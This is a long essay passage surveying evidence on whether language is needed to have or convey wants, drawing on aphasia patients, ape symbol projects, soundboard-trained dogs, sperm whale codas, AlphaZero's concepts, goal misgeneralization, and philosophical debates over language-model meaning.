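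This is some of the best evidence that lacking a language can limit what a person is able to want. A homesigner may want roughly seven eggs but be unable to want exactly seven. If so, he lacks the exact want itself, not just a way to express it. But people can often get an exact result without representing the number. Someone setting a table for seven guests can put down one plate for each person, with the goal that everyone has a plate. The study also does not establish that overcoming the limit requires learning a whole language. A memorised counting sequence might be enough.

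### Chelsea

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) describes a woman it calls Chelsea, who had little hearing from birth and first encountered language at 32. She grew up in a supportive family with six siblings, did chores and looked after the younger children. The family had no system of home signs, but she showed what she needed by pointing, gesturing and miming.

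After she received hearing aids, Chelsea learned many single words but very little grammar. One sentence the researchers recorded was "Two boy stand the play yard play." Her results on tests that required no speech were very uneven. She scored in the average to high average range at finding what was missing from a picture, but was consistently impaired at arranging pictures into a story. In another test, she solved every item that required completing a visual pattern, but only 20 per cent of those that required working out how several features were related.

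Baldo and colleagues suggest that Chelsea's limited language may partly explain this difference. A general intellectual impairment would probably have lowered all her scores. Her lack of schooling before age 32 is harder to rule out, because arranging pictures into a story draws on conventions that children learn from books. Her parents did well on the picture tests despite leaving school early, but each had completed at least six grades.

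Chelsea also had trouble with another person's point of view. She could choose the picture that matched her own view, but failed to choose the one that matched what the examiner saw from the side. Unless she misunderstood the instructions, this difficulty might have affected how well she conveyed her wants. For example, a person who does not consider what others can see may point at a shelf without noticing that a door hides it from the other person. Chelsea could still show that she was hungry, and people who knew her would often have been able to guess what she wanted.

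### Two men with global aphasia

Global aphasia, which is caused by brain damage, leaves people with severe trouble both producing and understanding language. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested two men with this condition, S.A. and P.R. They were 68 and 70 years old, and had lost their language about 22 and 15 years earlier.

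Neither man could name any of 60 pictures aloud. S.A. could write the names of 24, and P.R. could write two. They could not reliably tell who had done what to whom in sentences that would also make sense with the roles reversed, such as "the man kills the lion".

The main experiment used drawings of two people interacting. Some showed ordinary events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal, and others reversed the roles. The men judged whether each event was plausible and, in a separate task, whether a sentence matched the drawing.

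| | Plausible or not | Sentence matches drawing |
|---|---|---|
| S.A. | 91.0% | 60.8% |
| P.R. | 84.6% | 46.4% |
| Healthy people of similar age | 95.7% | 98.3% |

Guessing would have given a score of about 50 per cent in either task. Both men therefore understood most of the drawings but very few of the sentences about them. In the first task, they had to see who was arresting whom and compare this with what they knew of the world. Recognising the people was not enough, because the same police officer and criminal appeared in both versions.

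The same ability would be useful for having wants. A man might want his wife to phone his brother, which is different from wanting his brother to phone his wife. The experiment suggests that S.A. and P.R. could still represent such a difference, even though neither could reliably understand the sentence that expresses it. It did not test what they wanted.

Ivanova and colleagues also scanned 24 healthy young adults and analysed the results from 21 of them. Their language areas were more active when they judged whether the drawings were plausible than when they judged which way the drawings were moving. The researchers suggest that people may partly put the pictures into words, which could give them extra information about how likely an event is. If so, language helps with the task but is not necessary for it.

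Both men had used English for over four decades before they lost it, and they may well have used it to learn what police officers do. Their results show that this knowledge can survive the loss of language, but not that someone could acquire it without language.

### Whether losing language impairs thought

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue more generally in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that thinking does not require language. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what someone else believes, although they should be unable to reason if people thought in language. In healthy people, the brain's language areas respond strongly to sentences but very little to many demanding tasks that don't involve words. They add that some people have intact language despite serious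 problems with reasoning, so language does not guarantee thought either. They also point out that languages are well suited to communication. For instance, common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort.

Their position allows language to have a large effect on what people want, since they accept that it transmits knowledge between generations. A person who has never heard of Antarctica can't want to go there, even if they could think about the trip without words once they knew of the place.

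Baldo and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about reasoning without language. They gave the picture tests that Chelsea had taken to 60 people who had had a stroke in the left half of the brain. The 37 with aphasia averaged 35 per cent on arranging pictures into a story, compared with 61 per cent for those without it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of damage.

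In a second study, 81 people sorted cards by a rule they had to work out from being told "correct" or "incorrect", and the rule changed without warning. People with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six stages, and those without it completed 4.4. Those who had the most trouble understanding words did worst. Everyone with one of the two kinds of aphasia that most impair comprehension completed at most one stage.

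The researchers think this explains why other studies found reasoning intact. Patients described in those studies as having severe aphasia had mostly lost grammar but could still understand many single words. This was also true of S.A. and P.R., who matched spoken words to pictures correctly on 60 and 61 of 66 trials. They may therefore have been able to talk to themselves silently, using words without much grammar. Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who recovered from a stroke, reported something closer to a complete loss of language. She remembered a dramatic silence inside her head and trouble thinking problems through, although she could still think in pictures.

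However, strokes damage more than language, so they could have impaired both language and reasoning without one depending on the other. The people with aphasia in the first study had lost, on average, about four times as much brain tissue as the others, and statistical adjustments may not fully correct for so large a difference. They also scored 19.5 points lower on finding the missing part of a picture, which is supposed to require little reasoning. That gap was not statistically significant after the adjustments, but it was not much smaller than the 26-point gap in arranging pictures.

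Temporarily disrupting a small area of a healthy brain avoids some of these problems. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (2022), Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues used magnetic stimulation on 15 volunteers to inhibit part of Broca's area, which is important for grammar. The volunteers became worse at judging whether two differently worded sentences described the same people doing the same things, but not significantly worse at judging whether two "if" statements were logically equivalent. However, Baldo and colleagues link poor reasoning mainly to damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, which the stimulation did not target. So the experiment supports the view that reasoning doesn't depend on grammar, but leaves open whether it depends on understanding words.

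Even if it does, people with severe aphasia could still have wants. Baldo and colleagues claim only that language supports demanding kinds of reasoning, and they deny that thought in general must depend on it. A woman who cannot work out a hidden rule for sorting cards may still want tea rather than coffee. She might find it harder, though, to plan many steps ahead, and so to want the intermediate steps for the sake of the last one.

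### Conveying preferences with aphasia

Some people with aphasia know which word they want but can't say it. In one study that Baldo and colleagues cite, 82 per cent of participants reported hearing the word in their heads. These people have what they want in words and lack only a way to produce them. S.A. could sometimes do so by writing, but someone helping P.R. would have needed another method.

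Speech therapists often use pictures. In Talking Mats, a method developed in Scotland in the 1990s, a person places pictures of activities, foods or places under symbols for liking, disliking and being unsure. This requires much less language than answering a question. The therapist can also repeat the choice on another day, or check whether the person accepts a drink they chose and refuses one they rejected.

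Pictures are less useful for wants that involve relationships or conditions. Suppose a man wants to go home, but only if his daughter does not have to give up her job to look after him. Placing a picture of his house under "like" would leave out the condition about his daughter, and his family could end up doing something he does not want. A therapist who suspected that his wish depended on her job could put a picture of her at work beside one of her at his bedside and see which he moved next to the house, but a therapist without that suspicion might take his first answer as his whole preference.

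## Attempts to teach animals symbols and to decode their signals

People with aphasia can often point to a picture of something they can no longer ask for. Apes apparently cannot physically produce speech, so since the 1960s researchers have tried to give them a similar alternative by teaching them hand signs, plastic tokens and keyboards of symbols. If an ape has definite wants and lacks only a way to convey them, these symbols should let it do so.

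### Sarah's tokens

David Premack taught a chimpanzee called Sarah to place plastic tokens on a magnetic board in sequences such as "Mary give Sarah apple". The tokens did not resemble what they stood for, and the one for apple was a blue triangle. Premack once asked Sarah to choose the features of an apple from pairs such as red or green and round or square. When he repeated the questions with the blue triangle in place of the apple, she again chose red and round. She seems to have been thinking of the fruit rather than the token.

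The rest of the sequence is harder to interpret. The psychologist Herbert Terrace suggested that apes might memorise such sequences as routines in which only the last token depends on what they want. Sarah may have treated "Mary give Sarah" as the tokens she had to put on the board to get any fruit. As Beck pointed out, people still had to work out what her words meant. Offering her several fruits could show whether her token for apple meant apples in particular, but not whether she had any idea of giving.

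In Sarah's best-known experiment, published in 1978, Premack and Guy Woodruff used videos and photographs instead of the tokens. They showed her videos of a person with a problem, then let her choose between photographs of possible solutions. She chose a stick when the person was struggling to reach some bananas and a key when the person was stuck in a cage. Premack and Woodruff concluded that she understood what the person wanted and believed. Critics replied that she might only have learned that keys go with locks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three philosophers who commented on the study proposed testing instead whether an animal can recognise a false belief, and researchers have used versions of that test ever since.

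In another part of the study, the videos showed either a trainer Sarah liked or one she disliked. She tended to choose photographs of a good outcome for the trainer she liked and of a mishap for the one she disliked. If she was choosing what she wanted to happen, her choices revealed a more surprising want than her requests for fruit did.

### Nim's signs

Terrace ran his own project with a chimpanzee called Nim, whose teachers used signs from American Sign Language. Nim produced thousands of sign combinations, and Terrace at first thought some were sentences. He changed his mind after studying videos of the lessons, and explained why in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979).

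The videos showed that Nim's teachers had usually signed to him just before he signed. About 40 per cent of his signing repeated all or part of what the teacher had just signed, and he began only about 12 per cent of the exchanges. His longer combinations conveyed little more than his shorter ones. The longest had 16 signs but only repeated those for "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various orders.

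Terrace's analysis is strong evidence that Nim had not learned grammar, but weaker evidence that he couldn't convey what he wanted, because a chimpanzee doesn't need grammar to ask for an orange. But if his teacher had just signed "orange", Nim might only have been copying the sign. The teacher could have tested whether he wanted an orange by offering him one alongside a banana and seeing which he took.

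### Kanzi's keyboard

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh's team made this kind of check part of their method. *Spontaneous Symbol Acquisition and Communicative Use By Pygmy Chimpanzees (Pan paniscus)* (Savage-Rumbaugh, McDonald and colleagues, 1986) describes how a young bonobo, Kanzi, learned to use lexigrams, geometric symbols that each stand for a word. The researchers had been trying to teach eight of them to his mother, Matata, with little success. Kanzi often interrupted her lessons by jumping on her hand or the keys. When Matata went away for several months, the researchers discovered that he had begun to learn symbols himself.

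They never gave him formal training or made food depend on his using the right symbol. People pointed to lexigrams as they talked to him. They counted a symbol as part of his vocabulary only if he used it appropriately without prompting on nine out of ten occasions, and then confirmed by his actions what he meant on nine out of ten more. If he asked for a banana, for example, they might offer him apples, oranges and bananas to see which he took. If he asked to go to the treehouse, he had to lead them there.

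In warm weather the team left food at 17 places in a 55-acre wood. When Kanzi was almost three, he spent two afternoons there with a woman who had never visited the wood. At each stop he chose a photograph or lexigram from a set of six to ten, then led her to where that food was. She didn't know where the food was, so she could not have given him hints. His behavior is hard to explain unless he wanted to go to particular places and could tell her which.

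Even so, his symbols could be ambiguous. By the afternoon his companions were often carrying juice from the treehouse, so "juice" could mean either the juice in the backpack or a trip back to the treehouse. They had to ask him which he meant, and he answered by touching the pack or pointing toward the treehouse.

Sherman and Austin, two chimpanzees trained to use the same kind of symbols, could at first ask for some things that they could not name when someone held them up, and could name others that they could not ask for. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees' symbols did not yet refer to things as a child's words do. But a chimpanzee that presses one symbol when it wants a banana and another when it wants a drink has still shown people what it wants, even if neither symbol works as a name.

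### Requests and comments

Apes mostly use symbols to ask for things. Patricia Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh reported around 1990 that about 96 per cent of Kanzi's utterances were requests and only 4 per cent were statements. *Nonhuman Primates do Declare!*, a 2011 study by Heidi Lyn and others, compared three apes who used symbols with two children. Spontaneous comments made up a smaller proportion of the apes' utterances than of the children's, but the apes did name objects, comment on other individuals and refer to past and future events. Unlike the children, they rarely showed people things or remarked on who owned something.

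The apes' utterances were also short. Lyn, Greenfield and Savage-Rumbaugh (2011), in *Semiotic combinations in Pan*, found that two bonobos and a chimpanzee combined symbols in some of the ways two-year-olds do but mostly used one symbol at a time.

Apes may have little to communicate apart from requests. Wild apes seldom gesture to draw attention to something, and many researchers have thought they do so only to make requests. But Wilke, Lahiff and colleagues (2022), in *Declarative referential gesturing in a wild chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes)*, describe an adult chimpanzee who held out a leaf to her mother, apparently just to show it to her. Chimpanzees also give more alarm calls about a snake when their companions don't know about it, according to *Neuroanatomical correlates of individual differences in the object choice task in chimpanzees*. The leaf gesture is a single observation, which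 is too little evidence to show how often apes want to share their interests, but it counts against the view that they never do.

Another explanation is that people taught apes to make requests. Sarah got the apple when she asked for it correctly, but she would have received nothing for commenting on the weather. Researchers also chose the vocabulary, and an ape cannot comment on the weather without a symbol for it. Nim signed more spontaneously in relaxed company than during lessons, so the setting matters too. *The Impact of Environment on the Comprehension of Declarative Communication in Apes* reports that apes raised around human communication understood informative signals better than apes with an ordinary captive upbringing. Bonobos did no better than chimpanzees, which suggests that upbringing mattered more than species.

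Kanzi is a problem for the simplest version of this explanation, because his food did not depend on using symbols correctly and people commented to him all day. However, his requests still got him trips and games, whereas a comment would usually have got him only a reply. The deaf children who invented their own signs are harder to explain this way, because they commented readily even though nobody had taught them to. Training probably increased the proportion of requests, but apes are probably also less interested than children in commenting.

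To test this, researchers could give apes more symbols for things nobody can hand them, such as rain, yesterday's visitor or a noise outside. Austin, who had learned the symbol "scare" in a game in which someone put on a mask, once used it when another chimpanzee screamed outside the window. He wasn't asking for the game, though he might have been asking for reassurance.

### Dogs with soundboards

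Thousands of dog owners have recently tried a similar experiment at home, using buttons that play recorded words. The owner typically presses "outside" and opens the door, then also opens it whenever the dog presses the button, even by accident. Owners report that their dogs also learn to press buttons for "later", "help" and "love you".

Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, tested whether dogs understand the words played by soundboard buttons without help from their owners' behaviour. People can cue animals unintentionally, as the owner of the horse Clever Hans did when he thought it could do arithmetic. The researchers visited 30 dogs at home and covered the buttons' labels with coloured stickers. An experimenter who did not know which colour stood for which word pressed a button, then stood still for a minute. The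 experimenter wore headphones playing music to avoid hearing the word, and the owner wore headphones and a sleep mask. In a second experiment, the owners of another 29 dogs pressed the buttons or spoke the words themselves.

People who did not know which word the dog had heard then scored its behaviour from videos. After a word for play, the odds of play-related behaviour were about seven times higher than the average across the words tested, and the result for "outside" was similar. The dogs showed no clear response to words for food, perhaps because they were full or did not expect a meal at that hour. Overall, they responded appropriately only slightly more often than expected by chance.

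The experiments show that some dogs have learned what usually follows certain words, but did not test what the dogs meant when they pressed the buttons themselves. Another reason to want independent replications is that at least one member of the team worked for FluentPet, which sells such buttons.

Bastos, Houghton and colleagues (2024), in *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations*, analysed owners' records of how 152 dogs used their soundboards. Over 21 months, the owners recorded almost 195,000 uses, 29 per cent of which involved more than one button. The dogs' presses depended very little on their owners' presses, so the dogs were not simply copying. Across households with differently arranged boards, the dogs combined "food" with "play" more often, and "later" with "love you" less often, than expected from how often they pressed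 each button.

This makes it unlikely that most dogs pressed buttons at random. It is much weaker evidence that the dogs combined words into messages, because the researchers ignored the order of the buttons and split longer sequences into pairs. A dog that has learned that two buttons each bring something good might press one after the other. Owners may also have been more likely to record combinations that interested them. The researchers thought this bias would not explain patterns across so many homes, but English-speaking owners probably find many of the same combinations interesting.

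A dog that presses "love you" may only have learned that this makes its owner smile and come over. If that is what it wants, the button conveys the want well enough, even though the recorded words don't describe it. An owner could test what the dog wants by responding in different ways. If the dog kept pressing "outside" after the owner brought a toy, and stopped once the door was open, it probably did not just want attention. Researchers could also test outcome devaluation with buttons instead of levers, by feeding a dog until it was full and seeing whether it pressed "food" less but "outside" as often as before.

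### Structure in sperm whale codas

All these projects require the animal to learn signals that people invented. An alternative is to decode the signals animals already use. Sperm whales, for example, exchange short bursts of clicks called codas. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (2024), Sharma, Gero and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from a Caribbean clan of about 400 whales. Biologists had previously sorted the clan's codas into 21 types.

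The new analysis describes each coda by four features. A coda has one of 18 rhythms, depending on how its clicks are spaced, and one of five tempos, depending on how long it lasts. A whale can also lengthen or shorten its codas slightly from one to the next, and can add an extra click at the end. If every combination were possible, and a coda could be getting longer, getting shorter or staying the same, there would be

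18 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 540

distinguishable codas. Choosing one of 540 codas could convey about nine bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing one of 21 could convey between four and five. The whales do not use every combination, but they often use at least 143, which would allow about seven bits.

The whales seem to notice these features. When two whales overlapped, their codas differed in length by 0.099 seconds on average, compared with an expected 0.129 seconds if they had matched only the general type. A whale was also more likely to start or stop joining in after another whale's coda had an extra click.

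None of this shows what a coda means. A lock with four numbered dials has 10,000 settings, enough to encode more than 13 bits, but the settings don't refer to anything. Some codas carry information about which whale is calling, and others might serve only to keep companions together. Sharma and colleagues say that they studied the structure of codas rather than their meaning, and that they did not play recordings to whales to test their responses.

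Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues later found that codas also differ in the pitches they contain, somewhat as spoken vowels do (*Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, 2025). They argue that whales can combine these patterns freely with different click timings. If so, earlier descriptions grouped together some codas that sound different. Nobody yet knows whether the difference matters to the whales.

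### From structure to meaning

Researchers can learn what a signal means by changing the animals' surroundings and seeing whether the signal changes. Karl von Frisch worked out what the honeybee's waggle dance means partly by moving food and watching how the returning bees danced. The dance indicates the direction and distance of the food, so a person who can read it can find the food.

Researchers can also play signals back to animals. Japanese tits have one call that makes other tits look around for danger and another that makes them approach. In a 2016 study, Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues played the two calls one after the other. The birds looked around and approached when the calls came in their natural order, but responded much less when the researchers reversed them. The order evidently matters to the birds, which the researchers could not have established from recordings alone.

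For *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos* (2025), Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend recorded 700 calls and combinations of calls and noted over 300 details about the circumstances of each, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They treated calls made in similar circumstances as similar in meaning. They then tested whether the meaning of a combination was related to the meanings of its parts.

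Four kinds of combination passed this test. In three of them, one call seemed to change the meaning of the other, just as "bad dancer" means someone who dances badly, not a bad person who dances. One combination joins a "peep" with a "whistle". The researchers translate the peep roughly as "I would like to" and the whistle as roughly "let's stay together". Bonobos use this combination in delicate social situations, such as before mating.

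Wild bonobos already have a signal for wanting if "I would like to" is the right gloss for their peep. The evidence is about when they call, though, and many English phrases would fit the same occasions. The gloss makes it sound as if the caller were talking about its own desires, but a peep might express an intention or just excitement. Playing peeps to other bonobos might show what they expect the caller to do, but it would be harder to find out whether the caller meant to tell them.

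### Translation without examples

Computer programs can now translate between some human languages without training on translated sentences. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) considers whether this could work for whales. Like Quine's radical translator, the program would have no dictionary, and it could not even watch the whales as they called.

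It would rely on some translations being more plausible than others. Suppose that one candidate translation reads, "I just got back from the reef. At the reef, there were a lot of sea turtles." Another replaces the first "reef" with "ocean basin" and leaves the second alone. A language model, trained on a great deal of English, rated a passage like the first about 10,000 times more probable than one like the second. The program would look for a translator *f* that makes the recorded messages *x*₁ to *x*ₘ as plausible as possible overall, by minimising

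log(1/ρ(*f*(*x*₁))) + … + log(1/ρ(*f*(*x*ₘ))),

where ρ is the plausibility of an English text. A mistranslation might produce a few sensible sentences, but over millions of messages it should eventually produce nonsense.

They illustrate the idea with Welsh. A reader who knows that sharks eat sharks and salmon, and that salmon eat herring, sees three Welsh sentences about what eats what. One of them contains "siarc" twice, so "siarc" probably means shark. The word that appears with it in another sentence, "eog", is then probably salmon. In a simplified model of this kind, they prove that the error is very likely to be at most a constant multiple of

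log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α)√(*r* log *n* / *m*).

Here *n* is the number of things the English texts describe, *r* is the number the animals' messages describe, and *d* is the average number of facts about each thing. The number of recorded messages is *m*, and α measures how far the two sets of facts agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). More recordings reduce the second part of the formula but not the first. If agreement fell from 1 to 0.1, keeping the first part the same would require 100 times as many facts about each thing. Animals with more complex communication should therefore be easier to translate, provided they describe enough of the same world as people do.

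The proofs depend on strong assumptions. Someone must already have turned the sounds into text without losing anything important, which is hard to do for whale sounds if their vowel-like patterns matter. A correct translator must be among those the program searches, and the language model must give every correct translation a nonzero probability. The researchers tested the theory only on artificial languages. In one test, the program had to match nine items in one randomly generated language with items in another that had ten.

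The method has a more serious weakness with wants that people don't expect. It favours plausible translations, but a language model's estimate of what is plausible for a whale to want is based on human writing, so the program might replace an unfamiliar want with a familiar one. Goldwasser and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They define a correct translation as what a mermaid fluent in both languages would say, and suggest that she might render some messages only as "(something about echolocation)". People would then know the topic of a want but not what would satisfy it. They also acknowledge that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

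Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi doubt that artificial intelligence will remove the main obstacles to talking with animals. In *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023), they propose three conditions for doing so. People must use the animal's own signals rather than teach it new ones, do so in several contexts, and get the response that another member of its species would get. Lexigrams and soundboards fail the first condition. A robot that dances like a honeybee can direct bees towards a place, but it works only in one context, foraging.

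They also point out that people have to label the animals' behaviour for a program, and people may divide up an animal's life differently from the animal. Yovel's own team, for example, trained a program on about 15,000 calls from Egyptian fruit bats, and it could identify which of four situations a call came from with about 61 per cent accuracy. The researchers chose the four situations, which included quarrels over food and over sleeping places. If the bats distinguish several kinds of quarrel over food, the program was not trained to detect them.

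### What a translation would have to show

If a certain coda means "I want you to dive with me", a whale should produce it mainly when it is about to dive and has a companion nearby. The whale should stop calling if the companion follows, and repeat the coda or try something else if the companion stays at the surface, as infants do when an adult misunderstands their pointing. Other whales should tend to dive when they hear a recording of the coda. This translation should also predict the whales' behavior better than rivals such as "I am about to dive", which would give the caller no reason to repeat itself when nobody followed.

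These tests would be slow to carry out. Sharma and colleagues warn that playing recordings could have lasting effects on an already vulnerable population, and argue that researchers need to understand the structure of codas first. Dolphins may be easier to study in captivity. According to *The Relevance of Human Whistled Languages for the Analysis and Decoding of Dolphin Communication*, two young dolphins spontaneously imitated computer-made whistles and used them in fitting situations, such as when playing with the matching toy. But researchers still haven't identified the smallest meaningful parts of the dolphins' own whistles.

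Failure to translate codas would not show that whales have wants beyond human understanding. The recordings may be too few, or people may have divided the sounds in the wrong places. Most codas may only identify the caller, in which case researchers would have to look for a whale's wants in its behavior. Better evidence of a hidden want would be a whale that repeated a call to its companions, ignored most of what they did, and reliably stopped after certain actions that observers could not tell apart from the rest. Researchers would then have good reason to think that the whale wanted something in particular, and could investigate how those actions differed.

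## Studies of goals and concepts inside artificial systems

Biologists can record a whale's calls, but they can observe very little of what happens in its brain. Artificial neural networks, which are computer programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, are much easier to examine. Researchers can record the state of every unit exactly. They can also change one state, rerun the program from the same starting point and see what it does differently.

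Someone still has to interpret these measurements, as Armstrong pointed out about a complete simulation of a brain. But they may help with a weakness of choice tests, which reveal only the wants that an experimenter thought to test. Researchers can look for states that steer a network's behaviour without having names for them first.

Like the dog at the door, a network that has learned without language has no words for whatever guides it. Language models, by contrast, can produce sentences about wanting things, but it is unclear whether they want anything.

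### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, a program made by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, while a separate part of the program searches through ways the game might continue. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal states. This fits Minsky's suggestion that different minds will come across the same useful ideas, at least when they play by the same rules.

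Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for chess concepts that people do not have. (They had released a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.) They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps solve a task, and represented each one as a vector, a list of numbers that picks out a pattern in the network's activity. To find a concept, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in some position with a worse one it had considered. They looked for a vector *v* such that

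*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's state at that step of the better continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ its state at the same step of the worse one. The pattern is then at least as strong throughout the continuation that AlphaZero preferred. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many vectors can meet this condition, so they favoured those with few nonzero entries. Nobody had to know in advance what the pattern meant.

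Many of the resulting vectors would represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions in which the same vector favoured AlphaZero's choice. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts whose results they show, the student improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

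To test for novelty, they ran AlphaZero's own games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently reconstructed its vector better than the grandmasters' patterns did. This removed another 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both tests.

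Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of these concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
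| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. An answer was correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked an enemy pawn to advance, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance meant that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. The researchers thought the concept had to do with exploiting the opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces' positions, but acknowledged that their description might not capture it. The grandmaster solved none of the four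 puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's moves, and two of four afterwards.

The results suggest that examples can partly convey a concept that has no name. But the study included only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

The study is also poorly suited to finding concepts that humans could never learn, because its teachability test would tend to remove them. It is unclear how many concepts were discarded because the student network could not learn them. Even a clear failure would show only that one network could not learn the concept from those examples, and a grandmaster might have done better.

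These concepts also differ from AlphaZero's final goal. Its designers trained it to win, or at least to draw, which anyone who knows the rules can understand. The concepts guide its smaller aims along the way, such as getting the enemy pawn to advance. A spectator may therefore know AlphaZero's goal but have no idea why it moved its bishop. The neighbours of the alien by the lake had a deeper problem, since they could often follow its methods but did not know its goal.

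### A goal nobody intended

A network's final goal can also differ from the one its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the far right. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the network still made its way skilfully to the end of the level but missed the coin.

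Before the researchers moved the coin, the network's behaviour was equally consistent with trying to get the coin and trying to reach the end of the level. The network could not report which description was right, but moving the coin showed that the first was wrong. The second may also be wrong, because the network may have learned only to run right, which would be a habit rather than a goal. To find out, the researchers would need to test it on levels that end somewhere else.

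After identifying the problem, researchers found ways to reduce it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level went on to collect them wherever they were placed. *CoinRun* (2023) claims that a network pursued the coin after it kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards.

This experiment bears on Davidson's claim that a heat-seeking missile's apparent desire belongs to its engineers. The network's engineers wanted it to collect coins, so its tendency to run past the coins does not reflect their desires. Davidson could still deny that the network has any desires, but he would need a different explanation of why people are inclined to attribute this desire to it.

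### What a language model's words mean

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. If someone asks such a model what it wants, it will usually answer fluently. But its training text contains many sentences in which people say what they want, so it could do so whether or not it wanted anything.

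John Searle raised a similar doubt in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back answers that convince them a Chinese speaker is inside, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he is doing everything the program does.

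Some critics replied that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and still not understand Chinese. The critics can reply that there would then be two systems in one head, only one of which understands Chinese.

Searle's Chinese room also shows how a fluent system might conceal a want. Suppose the rules produce a note that says, in Chinese, "I would love some tea." Searle, who is inside the room following the rules, may hate tea. He may also be freezing, but unless the rulebook covers this, he has no way to ask for a blanket in Chinese. The example depends on having a man with his own wants inside the room, and it gives no reason to think a language model contains anything similar.

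In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text, such as a language model, cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate by them. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an underwater cable that two people on separate islands use to exchange messages. It learns to predict what they will write, then cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself. It manages small talk well. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has no useful advice, because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

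The bear example in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is less persuasive now, because current language models can give sensible advice about such emergencies. Many also learn from images. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice does not prove understanding, but that would mean the octopus's failure was not the main reason for their conclusion.

Other philosophers and scientists think that words can refer to things the speaker has never encountered, as people today can refer to Socrates by a name that earlier speakers passed down. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a model's words might refer in the same way, through the human text it learned from. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that much of a word's meaning depends on how its underlying concept relates to other concepts. A model might then grasp much of what "bear" means by representing how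 bears relate to forests, claws and danger.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both kinds of reply. They argue that a speaker's words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, a model that outputs "I want to help you" has said nothing true or false about itself.

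Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the view that models resemble printing presses, which pass on what people mean without meaning anything themselves. They argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from earlier human text. New names are harder for this view to explain. Suppose a woman describes a stray cat to a model, which calls the cat Biscuit and advises her to take Biscuit to a vet. No earlier text used "Biscuit" for this cat. If the model intended to name the cat, it is easy to explain why the word refers to the cat. A defender of the printing-press view might say that the name refers to the cat only once the woman accepts it.

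### The case for and against desires

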